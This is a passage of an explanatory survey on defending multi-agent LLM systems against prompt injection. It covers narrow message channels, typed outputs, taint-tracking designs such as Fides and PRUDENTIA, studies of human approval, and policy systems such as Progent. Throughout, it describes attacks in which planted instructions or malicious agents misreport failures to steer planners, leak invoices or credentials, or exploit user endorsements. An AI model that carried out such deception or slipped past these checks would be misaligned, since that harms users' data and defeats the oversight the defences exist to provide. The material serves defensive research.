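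Kaer's own channel is wider because an agent can report several conditions at once. Thirteen conditions allow at most 8,191 combinations per failure, which gives just under 39 bits over three repairs. Three repairs is an assumption, since the paper doesn't state its repair budget. Allowing only one condition per failure would reduce the limit to about 11 bits, but the planner would also learn less from honest agents.

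Even a very low limit doesn't make the system safe, because a single message can cause harm if one of the plans it can trigger is harmful. One of the attacker goals in Cintra was to move a subtask to a particular agent. A malicious agent could often achieve this by falsely reporting that it lacked a capability, since the planner then looked for an agent that had it. On GPT-5.6 Sol, attackers achieved this goal in 23% of trials against Kaer and 91% against Magentic-One.

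Mallick and colleagues also describe an attack that they did not test, in which a malicious agent repeatedly reports that an input is missing. The first suggested repair gives it the output of another subtask. The agent repeats the report until it stops receiving anything new, and then reports success. The user is never asked for permission, because each repair stays within the capabilities the user allowed. The attack is limited because the attacker can't see the full plan, each report uses up part of the repair budget, and the agents' policies still decide whose outputs the malicious agent may receive. But if those policies are loose, a few repeated messages could be enough to collect private data.

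A designer therefore has to examine the plans that the messages can lead to, as well as count the messages. Running the planner on all 585 histories before the task starts and inspecting the results might be feasible, although a planner whose output varies between runs would need several passes. Kaer instead checks each repair as it happens, so its protection depends on whether the policies rule out the harmful plans.

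### Types that carry more detail

Kaer's messages describe kinds of failure, while Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let a planner learn facts that fit certain data types. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and may return integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the designer has checked. It may combine these in short lists but may not return free text. They argue that a number or a listed choice cannot contain an instruction.

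They tested the idea on three agents:

| Agent | What the planner learns from untrusted text | Benign utility, undefended → defended | ASR, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Meeting scheduling | The time slots the other person proposed | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | The type of bug and the relevant places in the code | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

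The first two agents lost nothing measurable because the next decision requires only a score or a time slot. The meeting agent also replans, since it decides after each email whether to propose new times or book the meeting.

The bug-fixing agent is closer to the debugging case. The quarantined model reads a bug report and chooses one of 52 bug types, including the off-by-one error and the race condition from that example. It also returns the line numbers of suspicious code and the file's position in a numbered list of the repository's files. Ordinary software converts that position into a file name, so the planner gets a precise location without reading any text from the report. The agent still solved about a third fewer tasks than the undefended version. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the importance of natural-language context in real bug reports.

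Typed messages can also carry far more information than Kaer's. In a repository with 1,000 files of 500 lines each, a code location with one of the 8 available labels can take about a billion values, or roughly 30 bits (an illustrative calculation). None of these values can encode an instruction to create an unrelated file, which was the attacker's goal in the test. But a false bug report can still send the agent to the wrong part of the code. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their definition of prompt injection, so an ASR of zero does not rule it out.

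Someone also has to design a message format for each application. The bug-fixing format took considerable testing on a separate set of development tasks, so it would be hard to design a new one during an unfamiliar task.

### The billing case

Applying Kaer's published rules to Xiang and colleagues' billing example illustrates how much a planner can learn from a small vocabulary, though no one has run this as a test. Suppose the user allows web requests and code execution for this task, but not email. The first plan has a web agent fetch last week's invoices from `/v1/invoices` and a coding agent plot them. The billing service replies that the address is gone. The web agent reports "directive incorrect", which means it has checked something in its instruction, such as an address, and found it wrong.

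The planner doesn't learn which part of its instruction was wrong, but the address is an obvious candidate. The planner can write a new instruction to look up the current address in the service's documentation and then fetch the invoices. The web agent reads the page, finds `/v2/invoices/search`, and makes the call without passing the new address to the planner. The coding agent receives the data and adjusts to its new layout, and the task succeeds.

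The planted instruction to email the invoices to an outsider doesn't reach the planner either. If the web agent follows it, the gateway blocks the call because the subtask has no email capability. The attacker could still succeed with the other attack, replacing the new address with that of their own server. Kaer's gateway checks which tool an agent calls but not the arguments, so an agent with a general tool for web requests could send its access credentials to that server. The branching plan for the same task avoided this because the planner itself had written the legitimate server's name.

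The repair worked because the planner could guess where the missing information was and send an agent that could use it directly. Suppose instead that the documentation says the invoices have moved from the web service to one of several company databases. The web agent can report that it lacks a capability, but the vocabulary cannot express which database holds the invoices. The planner might guess that it needs the database agent, since that agent is in the register, but it would still have to tell the agent to search all the databases or try them one at a time until the repair budget ran out.

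The numbered list that Jacob and colleagues use for files suggests a partial remedy. If the company kept a trusted catalogue of its data sources, a quarantined model could read the documentation and return the position of the right entry. The planner would then know which source to use, and the attacker could only choose among sources the company already trusts. But when the new address or database name appears only in free text, the catalogue has no entry for it. The planner can still have software pass the name to a tool as a hidden value, but it cannot use the name to decide which agent or capability the next step needs.

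## What if the agent may read anything but loses authority when it does?

A planner that opens the documentation page itself can learn the new address or the database's name however the page words it, but it also reads whatever an attacker has planted there. Some designs accept this and limit what the agent may do afterwards. They use information-flow control, a computer security technique that labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. Dorothy Denning set out its mathematical basis in 1976.

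### Labels and taint

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written or altered it. The confidentiality label lists who may read it or, in the simplest version, marks it as public or secret.

When software or a model combines several pieces of data, the result is labeled untrusted if any source was untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. For example, Costa and colleagues explain that if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text derived from both. The notation ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that label ℓ₂ is at least as strict as label ℓ₁.

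Software can track a value through a conventional program line by line, but any word in a language model's context may have influenced its output. The usual solution is to give the whole context the combined label of everything in it, and to give that label to every tool call the model then chooses. One email from a stranger therefore makes the context untrusted, or tainted, for the rest of the task.

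Before each tool call, ordinary software compares these labels with limits set by the policy. Suppose the planner's context has label ℓ when it chooses a tool *f*, and the call's arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. The policy sets a limit π_f for the context and a limit πᵢ for each argument:

The call may run if and only if ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every *i*.

No model takes part in this comparison, so there is nothing for an injection to persuade.

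Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two policies that they consider sufficient for most tools. "Trusted action" allows a call only if the planner chose it in a trusted context, which suits consequential actions such as paying a bill or deleting a file. "Permitted flow" allows a call to send data only if every recipient may already read that data.

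Tools that send data need to satisfy only one of these policies. If a user asks the agent to send a confidential report to an outside lawyer, and nothing untrusted has entered the context, the software allows it on the assumption that the user intended it. Once the context is tainted, the agent can send the report only to people who are already allowed to read it. Under permitted flow, an injection can still make the agent send a message, but the policy limits who can learn something from it.

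### How Fides works

Costa and colleagues built these rules into Fides. When a tool returns a result, Fides checks the label on each field. It shows the planner the fields that would not make its context's label stricter, and replaces the others with named variables. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the planner might see the amounts and dates but only placeholders for the descriptions, which the senders wrote. It can do three things with a hidden value:

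- It can pass the value on unseen. The planner puts the variable's name in a tool call and the software fills in the contents. The context stays trusted, so a policy can accept an untrusted message body while still requiring a trusted recipient.
- It can query the value. A quarantined model answers a question about the hidden text, and Fides stores the answer in another variable that inherits the text's labels.
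- It can open the value. The planner then reads the contents, and its context becomes tainted.

To check emails for a meeting request, the planner fetches the emails without seeing their contents and has the quarantined model answer yes or no to whether they contain one. The planner reads only that answer. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable and passes the variable to the calendar tool. Fides can record in the label that the answer could only be yes or no, and a policy may then allow it because it carries at most one bit. However, Costa and colleagues did not relax the policies this way in their AgentDojo tests.

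An agent that opens untrusted text in full can still search, read more and replace its plan, using everything it has read. If it chooses a forbidden call, the software returns an error and the planner can look for another route. An attacker may by then control the plan completely, but the software will run only the calls that the policies still allow.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for long-running agents built on a similar principle. Untrusted text may still change an agent's plan, but the system is meant to prevent the changed plan from giving the agent more authority. It also separates confidentiality from integrity, so approving a recipient for secret data does not make untrusted data trusted.

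### The billing case after the page is open

This illustration applies Fides's rules to the billing case; nobody has run it as a test. Assume that the billing service belongs to the company, so its replies are trusted, and that only finance staff may read the invoices. Outsiders can edit the documentation page, so it is untrusted.

The "410 Gone" error comes from the trusted service, so the planner sees it and decides to fetch the documentation. Fides hides that page from the planner. As in the branching plan, the planner can then write the server's name itself and pass on the path that the quarantined model extracts. The server's reply inherits the path's untrusted label, so Fides hides the invoices too, even though they come from the company's own server. The quarantined model can still extract the figures for the chart. The agent has changed its plan without tainting its context, and the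 planted instruction to email the invoices has not reached the planner.

This works only while the planner knows what to ask. If the page explains that the invoices are now in one of several databases, and that each needs a different tool, the planner may have to open the page. After that, the policies would treat its next calls as follows:

| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read another public documentation page | Allowed | It changes nothing, and the context contains no secrets yet |
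| Query the company database that the page names | Allowed if the policy counts it as harmless reading | The data stays with the agent |
| Email the invoices to an outsider | Blocked | The context is untrusted and the recipient may not read the invoices |
| Email the chart to a colleague in finance | Allowed | The colleague may already read the invoices |
| Send access credentials to a server that the page names | Blocked if the policy counts web requests as sending data | The server may not receive the credentials |
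| Run newly written plotting code | Blocked if the policy counts running code as consequential | The planner wrote the code in an untrusted context |

Three of these results depend on how the tool is classified. In a test with a web browser, Kolluri and colleagues counted opening a web address as consequential. Under that rule, the agent could read the new billing address but not open it. A looser rule that treats every web request as reading would let the attacker's server collect the credentials. The order of the calls also matters. Once the agent has read the invoices, even a request for a public page could carry figures from them in its address, so a careful policy would block that too.

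The debugging case is worse. If an attacker's text can reach the test log, opening the log taints the context. The next steps, editing the code and running it, are both consequential, so the agent could work out what is wrong and explain it to the developer but could not fix it.

### How many tasks survive the checks

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. They compared it with an undefended agent and with an ordinary agent that has the same labels and checks but no hidden variables, so its context becomes tainted as soon as a tool returns untrusted data. This table gives benign utility with o1, along with the share of tasks in each area that Costa and colleagues classified as data-dependent:

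| Area | Data-dependent tasks | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Fides completed about 61% of tasks averaged over the four areas, and the undefended agent completed 84% (calculated from the table). The loss was 40 percentage points in banking and 33 in Slack, where many tasks are data-dependent, compared with 6 in workspace. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Opening the file taints the context, and the policies then block the payment or the change to the user's details. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended.

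In principle, Fides can complete every data-independent task under these policies, or 56.2% of tasks in banking and 57.1% in Slack. With o1 it came close to both figures, though partly by luck. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. In the GPT-4o runs, the planner sometimes judged a payment suspicious from its amount alone and never opened the description, so its context stayed trusted and it changed the password.

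By these percentages, about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent, while Xiang and colleagues say 6 need a change of plan or policy. The definitions differ, since a plan with branches written in advance can handle some data-dependent tasks without being revised.

In travel, the ordinary agent with checks did better than Fides. Many travel tools may run in a tainted context as long as no confidential data leaks, so hiding data helped little and made planning harder. Model quality also matters. Costa and colleagues found that with GPT-4o, the Fides planner often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that tainted its context. Fides averaged about 50% utility with GPT-4o, both with and without an attack, while the undefended agent fell from 84% without an attack to 72% with one (averages calculated from the paper's figures).

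Kolluri and colleagues later tested Fides with o3-mini, a newer reasoning model. Fides completed 50.1% of AgentDojo tasks without needing a person's approval for any call, while the ordinary agent with checks completed 35.5%. On WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks that are all data-independent, an agent built on Fides blocked every attack, and none of its calls needed approval.

Fides gets its security from the policy checks rather than from hiding text. With GPT-4o and the checks turned off, 21 injections succeeded, because the planner could open hidden text and then take any action. With the checks on, AgentDojo recorded three successes, all of which Costa and colleagues dismissed after inspecting them by hand. The benchmark counts some calls as successes even though the policies blocked them, and others that the policies deliberately allow, such as a Slack message that contains no link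 and reveals nothing new to its readers.

Two choices in the experiment make the zero less impressive. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targets it, so the labels were certain to match the attacks. In real use, nobody knows in advance where attackers will write. Also, the policy for the payment tool checked only the context in which the planner chose to pay, not where the recipient's account number came from. An attacker who altered the number in an invoice could therefore redirect a payment that the user had asked for, as long as the planner passed the number on without reading it.

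### Hiding more, or tracking more finely

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) splits the agent into a trusted agent, which sees identifiers in place of untrusted data, and an untrusted agent with fewer permissions, which processes the data itself. Guardrails add checks when untrusted data is about to influence a privileged tool, and according to Kolluri and colleagues, the system asks the user to authorise such uses. On AgentDojo, it scored 55.67% on a combined measure of usefulness and security, compared with 27.84% for an ordinary agent, and no attack against it succeeded.

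Replacing data with an identifier also removes information the planner may need. Costa and colleagues measured the extreme case with a version of Fides that can pass hidden values on but cannot query or open them. With o1 and the policy checks on, it completed about 20% of tasks, averaged across the four areas, which was a third of the full version's rate. Prompt Flow Integrity is less restrictive, since its untrusted agent can work with the hidden data, but its planner has the same difficulty whenever the next step depends on hidden wording.

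*RTBAS* (2025), by Zhong, Chen and colleagues, describes a way to make taint more precise. Most of the context has no bearing on the next call, so the call inherits labels only from the relevant parts, and the software redacts the rest. One version of the system uses a language model to identify the relevant parts, and another uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link its output to parts of its input. On AgentDojo, the system blocked every attack that violated its policy, with a loss of less than 2% in utility under attack.

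Here a model decides which labels apply, and Costa and colleagues warn that relying on model decisions can dilute a security guarantee. Redaction addresses much of this concern because the planner chooses the call without seeing the passages that the judge dismissed as irrelevant. If the judge wrongly dismisses a malicious passage, the planner never sees it, and if the passage was useful, the agent loses information but not security. An attacker might still be able to steer the agent by influencing which passages the judge keeps.

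*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), by Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, presents a third system, f-secure. A planner that sees only trusted data writes a structured plan, and components that handle untrusted data execute and refine it. Wu and colleagues prove that the formal model is secure, but Costa and colleagues object that the implementation lets untrusted data affect the plan through implicit flows. An implicit flow passes information by influencing a choice rather than by copying data, as in branch steering.

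### What the guarantee promises

A correct taint-tracking system guarantees that untrusted text cannot cause a call that the policies forbid, whatever the text contains and however well it deceives the model. But this guarantee depends on the labels, the policies and the tools:

- The labels must be correct. Costa and colleagues inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. If an attacker can write to a field labelled as trusted, the checks ignore the attack.
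- The policies must cover every way to cause harm. Costa and colleagues had to add a rule against sending untrusted links, because a link can carry private data to the server it points to. Like CaMeL, Fides does not check the final reply to the user.
- The tools must do what their descriptions claim and must label their results properly. As with a fixed plan, the user's request must also be free of attacker text.

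Fides also deliberately leaves a gap in confidentiality. It enforces explicit secrecy, which prevents the agent from copying a secret to where outsiders can see it, but doesn't prevent outsiders from inferring the secret from the agent's actions. For example (not one from the paper), an agent might book a cheap hotel when a confidential budget is low and an expensive one otherwise. The booking reveals something about the budget even if no message mentions it. Costa and colleagues argue that stopping such leaks would amount to banning any call with publicly visible effects once the agent has read a secret.

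Branch steering violates noninterference, a stronger property that covers implicit flows as well as direct copying. For integrity, noninterference requires that two runs differing only in their untrusted inputs produce the same trusted outputs. Garby and colleagues prove a version of this for every program in their LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. The proofs, which a computer has checked, also cover programs that a model writes during the task. Because model outputs are random, the theorem compares the probabilities of outcomes instead of single outcomes.

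Untrusted data may still affect whether a run finishes, and Garby and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can reveal. If two such runs fail to finish with probabilities *p* and *q*, the distance between their distributions of visible outcomes is at most (*p* + *q*)/2. With hypothetical failure rates of 10% and 20%, no visible outcome can differ in probability by more than 15 percentage points. If both runs always finish, the distributions must be identical.

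Noninterference does not guarantee that the agent completes its task, that the source labels are right, or that anyone put a check on a dangerous tool. The theorem also treats tools as part of the program, so it doesn't cover a real bank or mail server that behaves unexpectedly. Another exception is that a program can endorse untrusted data, which lets that data influence trusted outputs. The proof still shows that endorsing data cannot cause a secret to leak.

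Garby and colleagues tested these limits with Randori, an agent they wrote in the calculus. It first practises in a simulated world, where it can revise its plan after errors without learning anything from real data, and then runs the finished plan. This avoids the leak in CaMeL's retry loop. However, the agent would be unable to replan after a surprise in the live run, such as the retired billing address, unless its plan already allowed for it.

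Randori's planner can also write endorsements into the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 trials with endorsements and 30 without. Across three models, it resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. In two-thirds of those runs, the attack was easy to resist because it needed a call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so the more informative figure is 2 failures in the 423 harder runs.

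In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsements, the agent blocked this attack but could not make the legitimate payment either. Telling the two payments apart would require judging the file's contents, and a label records only where the file came from.

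## What does asking the user add?

A label shows that a payment request came from an untrusted file, but the user may know whether they owe the money. Some agents therefore turn to the user when the software cannot settle a question. They can ask the user to approve one of three things:

- A whole plan. The user reads the intended steps before the agent starts. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend such a check, by a person or a separate model, when a wrong plan could be costly or irreversible.
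- A single action. The agent stops just before a payment, an important email or a change to a live database, and waits for the user to allow that one call.
- A piece of data. The user reads an email or document and vouches for it, which is endorsement by a person.

A user who approves a plan at the start can catch the planner's mistakes but not an injection, because the agent hasn't read any injected text yet. If the agent replans, the user has to review each new plan to catch an attacker's influence. Approving a single action lets the user see the exact recipient and amount. Endorsing data has the widest effect, because it covers whatever the agent later does with that data.

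### How PRUDENTIA decides when to ask

Fides gives its planner no information about which policies the software will enforce. The planner may open an email that it could have handled without reading, and the software then blocks the payment it planned to make next. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of Fides to avoid this. Its tool descriptions state whether a call is consequential, sends data or is always allowed, and the planner tracks whether its own context is still trusted.

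The planner's instructions tell it to interrupt the user as little as possible. At the start of a task, it lists the calls it expects to make and the policy on each. Before it opens a hidden value, it must write down why it cannot pass the value on unseen or query it through the quarantined model, what it expects to find, and which consequential calls will follow. It then chooses between two ways of opening the value:

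- If it expects to make more than one consequential call afterwards, it asks the user to endorse the text. If the user agrees, the software relabels the text as trusted and the planner's context stays trusted.
- If it expects to make at most one, it opens the text without asking. The context is then tainted for the rest of the task, and the software asks the user to approve that one call.

These instructions are only a prompt, and the planner may follow them badly. The labels and checks still come from Fides, so the software stops any call that breaks a policy, even if the planner opens too much. Opening too much does cause extra interruptions or a failed task.

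In one test run, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from a recent email. The planner classified both tasks as needing no consequential calls, so it opened the calendar entries and then the email, and finished without asking the user for endorsement. However, the reply contained a link from an untrusted email, and the search had also found a message from a different sender at an aol.com address. The policies do not check the final reply, so the user still had to judge whether the link was genuine.

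### One endorsement or ten approvals

Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the benefit of endorsement with an email containing ten to-do items, each of which requires a consequential call. If the planner opens the email without endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten tasks after one interruption.

Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item telling the agent to send a private report to an outside address (this addition is not from the paper). With separate approvals, the user sees a request to send the report to a stranger and can refuse it. With endorsement, the user has to notice the extra item while reading the email. If they miss it, the software treats it as trusted along with the other ten, because the label applies to the whole text.

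The eleventh item would also pass the confidentiality check. The context is still trusted after an endorsement, so under the rules PRUDENTIA takes from Fides, the software would let the agent send the report to anyone. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately gave users no way to release private data in bulk, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. However, endorsing a document that contains a planted instruction can have the same effect as a bulk release.

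This risk would be smaller if the user vouched only for a single address, or a list of ten short items, that the quarantined model had extracted, although an injection might corrupt the extraction. PRUDENTIA's instructions don't allow such an endorsement, because the planner may open only original texts and never the quarantined model's answers. The planner must also ask for endorsement when it expects to make several consequential calls, and in those tasks a planted instruction is hardest to notice among the legitimate ones.

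Separate approvals avoid this problem, but an approval protects the user only if the agent carries out exactly the action that the prompt showed.

### Counting interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons treated defended agents unfairly. Researchers counted the tasks a defended agent completed without help, and compared them with the tasks an undefended agent completed when it was free to do anything. In practice, many products make an undefended agent ask before consequential actions. They therefore propose two measures that count how often a person has to step in. Let *v*(τ) be the number of interventions in a run τ, whether approvals or endorsements:

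- HITL load (short for human in the loop) is the sum of *v*(τ) over all the tasks the agent completes.
- TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* interventions each. TCR@0 counts only tasks completed without help, and TCR@∞ counts all completed tasks.

They tested the agents on AgentDojo without attacks, assuming that the user would approve every request. Each cell below gives TCR@0, then TCR@∞, then HITL load, averaged over five runs:

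| Model | Agent that asks before every consequential action | Fides | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% / 72.2% / 59.4 | 50.3% / 56.3% / 7.8 | 42.5% / 61.4% / 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 24.3% / 62.5% / 48.2 | 50.1% / 64.3% / 18.8 | 59.1% / 69.8% / 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 32.8% / 70.1% / 48.6 | 53.2% / 75.7% / 36.8 | 59.4% / 73.2% / 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% / 72.3% / 52.0 | 57.1% / 78.9% / 41.3 | 72.7% / 80.0% / 7.3 |

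With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without help, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 24.3% for the agent that always asks. With o4-mini, it completed slightly fewer tasks than Fides, a difference within the variation between runs, but needed about half as many interventions. Across AgentDojo's 97 tasks, that is roughly one intervention for every four completed tasks, compared with one for every two with Fides (calculated from the table).

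The gain depends on the model. GPT-4o completed more tasks without help and needed fewer interventions with plain Fides. GPT-5 gained the most from PRUDENTIA, and nearly every task it completed took at most one intervention. Planning also costs more. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cost 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task, depending on the area, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for Fides. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost.

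The gap between the first two figures in each cell is the share of tasks that depended on the user. It is 10.7 percentage points for PRUDENTIA with o3-mini, 7.3 for PRUDENTIA with GPT-5, and 21.8 for Fides with GPT-5. A designer who did not trust users' judgement could block every call that fails a check instead of asking about it. With PRUDENTIA and GPT-5, that would lower benign utility by at most about 7 points, and perhaps less if the planner found another way to complete the task.

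HITL load understates how often a real user would be interrupted, because it leaves out failed tasks. In most failed runs, the agent repeatedly tried calls that the policies did not allow. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would notice the agent was making no progress and stop it.

### Where the zero attack success rates come from

Kolluri and colleagues report that no attack on AgentDojo succeeds against any of these agents, even the one with no labels. This result depends partly on their untested assumption that a person would review and stop every consequential call that an injection caused. The rest of the evaluation assumes that the same person approves every legitimate call. For an agent that asks about everything, the first assumption provides all of the protection. Fides and PRUDENTIA depend on it whenever a call fails a policy check and the software asks the user instead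 of blocking it, and PRUDENTIA also depends on it whenever it asks for an endorsement.

On WASP, the benchmark of browser tasks, no attack diverted PRUDENTIA, and it needed no human intervention. WASP has 84 attack cases on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. The user wants to comment on a post or upvote it, and an attacker has planted instructions in a post or issue. Kolluri and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent at all, even if it did not reach the attacker's final goal. Depending on the model, attacks diverted the undefended agent in 15% to 29% of cases on GitLab and 36% to 61% on Reddit. PRUDENTIA completed more user tasks than the undefended agent in seven of the eight comparisons and as many in the other, because the planted text often confused the undefended agent.

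Much of this zero comes from the set-up. The experimenters marked all user-written text on the site as untrusted and hid it from the planner, and marked the site's own buttons and text boxes as trusted. All the attacks were in the hidden text. The agent can post a comment or click the upvote button without reading the post, so the planner never had a reason to open the attacker's text. The test shows that hiding text works well when the task does not need it, but it does not test endorsement or how well an agent can replan after reading something an attacker wrote.

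### How people respond when an agent asks

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested how well people supervise an agent. They gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

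Three of the six plans had flaws. Among participants who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% said they trusted these flawed plans to give a correct outcome (calculated from the study's figures). Their trust was less misplaced in the credit card task, because the agent often paid the bill correctly despite the flaw in its plan, than in the currency task. There, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. Without a change to the plan, the agent never completed the task, yet 80% to 89% of these participants trusted the plan.

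Letting people edit the plans helped only a little. Between 10% and 13% of the participants who could edit got the currency task right. On the three tasks whose plans were already good, editing made the plans slightly worse on average. Having people approve each action did not fix the currency task either, because people checking actions one by one can easily overlook a missing one. It did help with the trip task, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Success rose from 6% with no user involvement to 23% when people could correct the actions.

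Involving users did not consistently improve accuracy, and it increased their mental workload. The study had no attacker, so it shows only how people handle an agent's accidental errors. The model is also old, and current agents probably write better plans. But an attacker would try to make a malicious step look plausible, which should make it harder to spot than an accidental error.

Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which users who face frequent prompts begin to approve them without much thought. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem among users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

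Most requests are probably harmless, so the 97% does not prove carelessness. The figure for plans suggests that people look at a plan more critically than at a single command. But they may reject plans because they want a different software design, so the figure does not show that they would notice an attack.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers working in a coding environment. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

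Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. Even so, they fell far short of the perfect reviewer that Kolluri and colleagues assume. If users refused attackers' calls at the same rate, about 86 of every 100 calls that reached a prompt would go ahead. This figure is only an illustration, since a planted email request may be easier or harder to judge than a dangerous command.

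The decline over a session supports PRUDENTIA's aim of asking less often, because users may pay more attention to each prompt when they see fewer. But the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts alone would not make approval reliable.

Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. Most of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. For these users, the fair comparison for PRUDENTIA is an agent that rarely asks. Such an agent completes more tasks without help than one that always asks, but it has less protection.

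### Questions a user can answer

Xiang and colleagues argue that agents should ask users about ambiguity as well as risky actions. If a user asks for a summary of all urgent emails, only the user can say what counts as urgent, however much the model improves. They also want a person to be available when an agent changes its plan or policy and it is unclear whether the change serves the user's goal. But they accept that people also fall for malicious instructions, as in their bug-report example.

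The billing case involves both kinds of question, as applying PRUDENTIA's rules to it illustrates. Suppose the planner has to open the documentation page to learn which database holds the invoices, and the only consequential call it expects to make afterwards is to run the plotting code. It opens the page without asking for endorsement, and the user later gets a prompt to approve the code. If the planted instruction redirects the planner, the user gets a second prompt, asking for approval to email last week's invoices to an unfamiliar address. Most people could tell that this had nothing to do with a chart. The plotting code is harder to judge, because an attacker might get the planner to add a line that uploads the data, and many users could not spot it.

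If the planner had asked for endorsement instead, the user would have had to vouch for a page of technical documentation. They might know that the page belongs to the billing service, but not that outsiders can edit it. If they approved it, the agent could email the invoices without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that PRUDENTIA's prompts display information such as where data came from and who can write to it, because attackers cannot alter these labels. They leave the design of the prompts to future work, including how to stop attackers from manipulating what the user sees.

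Debugging makes both approval and endorsement burdensome. For example, if the log is untrusted, ten rounds of repair would take 20 approvals, one for each edit and each test run, or ten endorsements, one for the new log from each run. Endorsement interrupts the developer half as often, but they would have to read every log closely enough to notice a planted instruction, which is much of the work they wanted the agent to do.

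## What happens when the rules are rewritten during the task?

Much of the approval work is repetitive. Approving one test run doesn't change the policy, so the agent has to ask again after the next edit. Some systems instead revise the policy during the task, so that one decision can cover later calls of the same kind. They can also tighten the policy as the agent learns what the task requires.

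*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps a list of permitted tool calls and lets the agent choose freely among them. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds an expected order of calls and checks every departure from it. In both systems, a language model writes the initial rules from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data.

### Progent's rules

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and may set conditions on the call's arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look a value up in a list, or match text against a pattern. For the billing task, a policy might look like this (an illustration in simplified notation, not taken from the paper):

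```
allow  read_page   when { }                                        # standing rule
forbid send_email  when { not (recipient in company_addresses) }   # standing rule
allow  web_get     when { url matches "https://billing.example/v1/invoices.*" }
allow  run_code    when { }
```

Ordinary software checks every call against this list. It applies the forbid rules first, so they override any allow rule, and it blocks a call that matches no rule. The policy above has no rule that allows email, so the agent cannot send any. The ban on outside recipients would matter only if a later change allowed email.

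When the software blocks a call, it can end the run, ask the user, or return a message to the agent. By default, it returns a message with the reason for the block and an instruction to try other tools or arguments for the user's task. The agent can then replan within the same rules.

The first two rules are what Shi and colleagues call generic policies, handwritten rules that stay fixed across tasks. The software checks them first, and no later change can lift their bans. Their permissions also take precedence, so the agent may read any web page even if the rules for this task are stricter.

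A language model writes the other two rules. It receives the user's request and the descriptions of all the tools, leaves out tools the task doesn't need, and restricts the arguments of the rest. Unlike a fixed plan, these rules don't set the order or number of calls.

### Narrowing and expanding a policy

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a banking agent to send money to Apple, based on earlier transactions. The agent does not yet know Apple's account number, so the first policy has to allow transfers to any account. Once a trusted lookup tool returns the number, the system can narrow the policy to that account.

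Sometimes the policy has to be loosened instead. For example, an agent collecting employees' hobbies from Slack for the company website may find that one employee has posted a link to a blog. Opening the blog was not part of the original task, so the policy has to be changed before the agent can read it.

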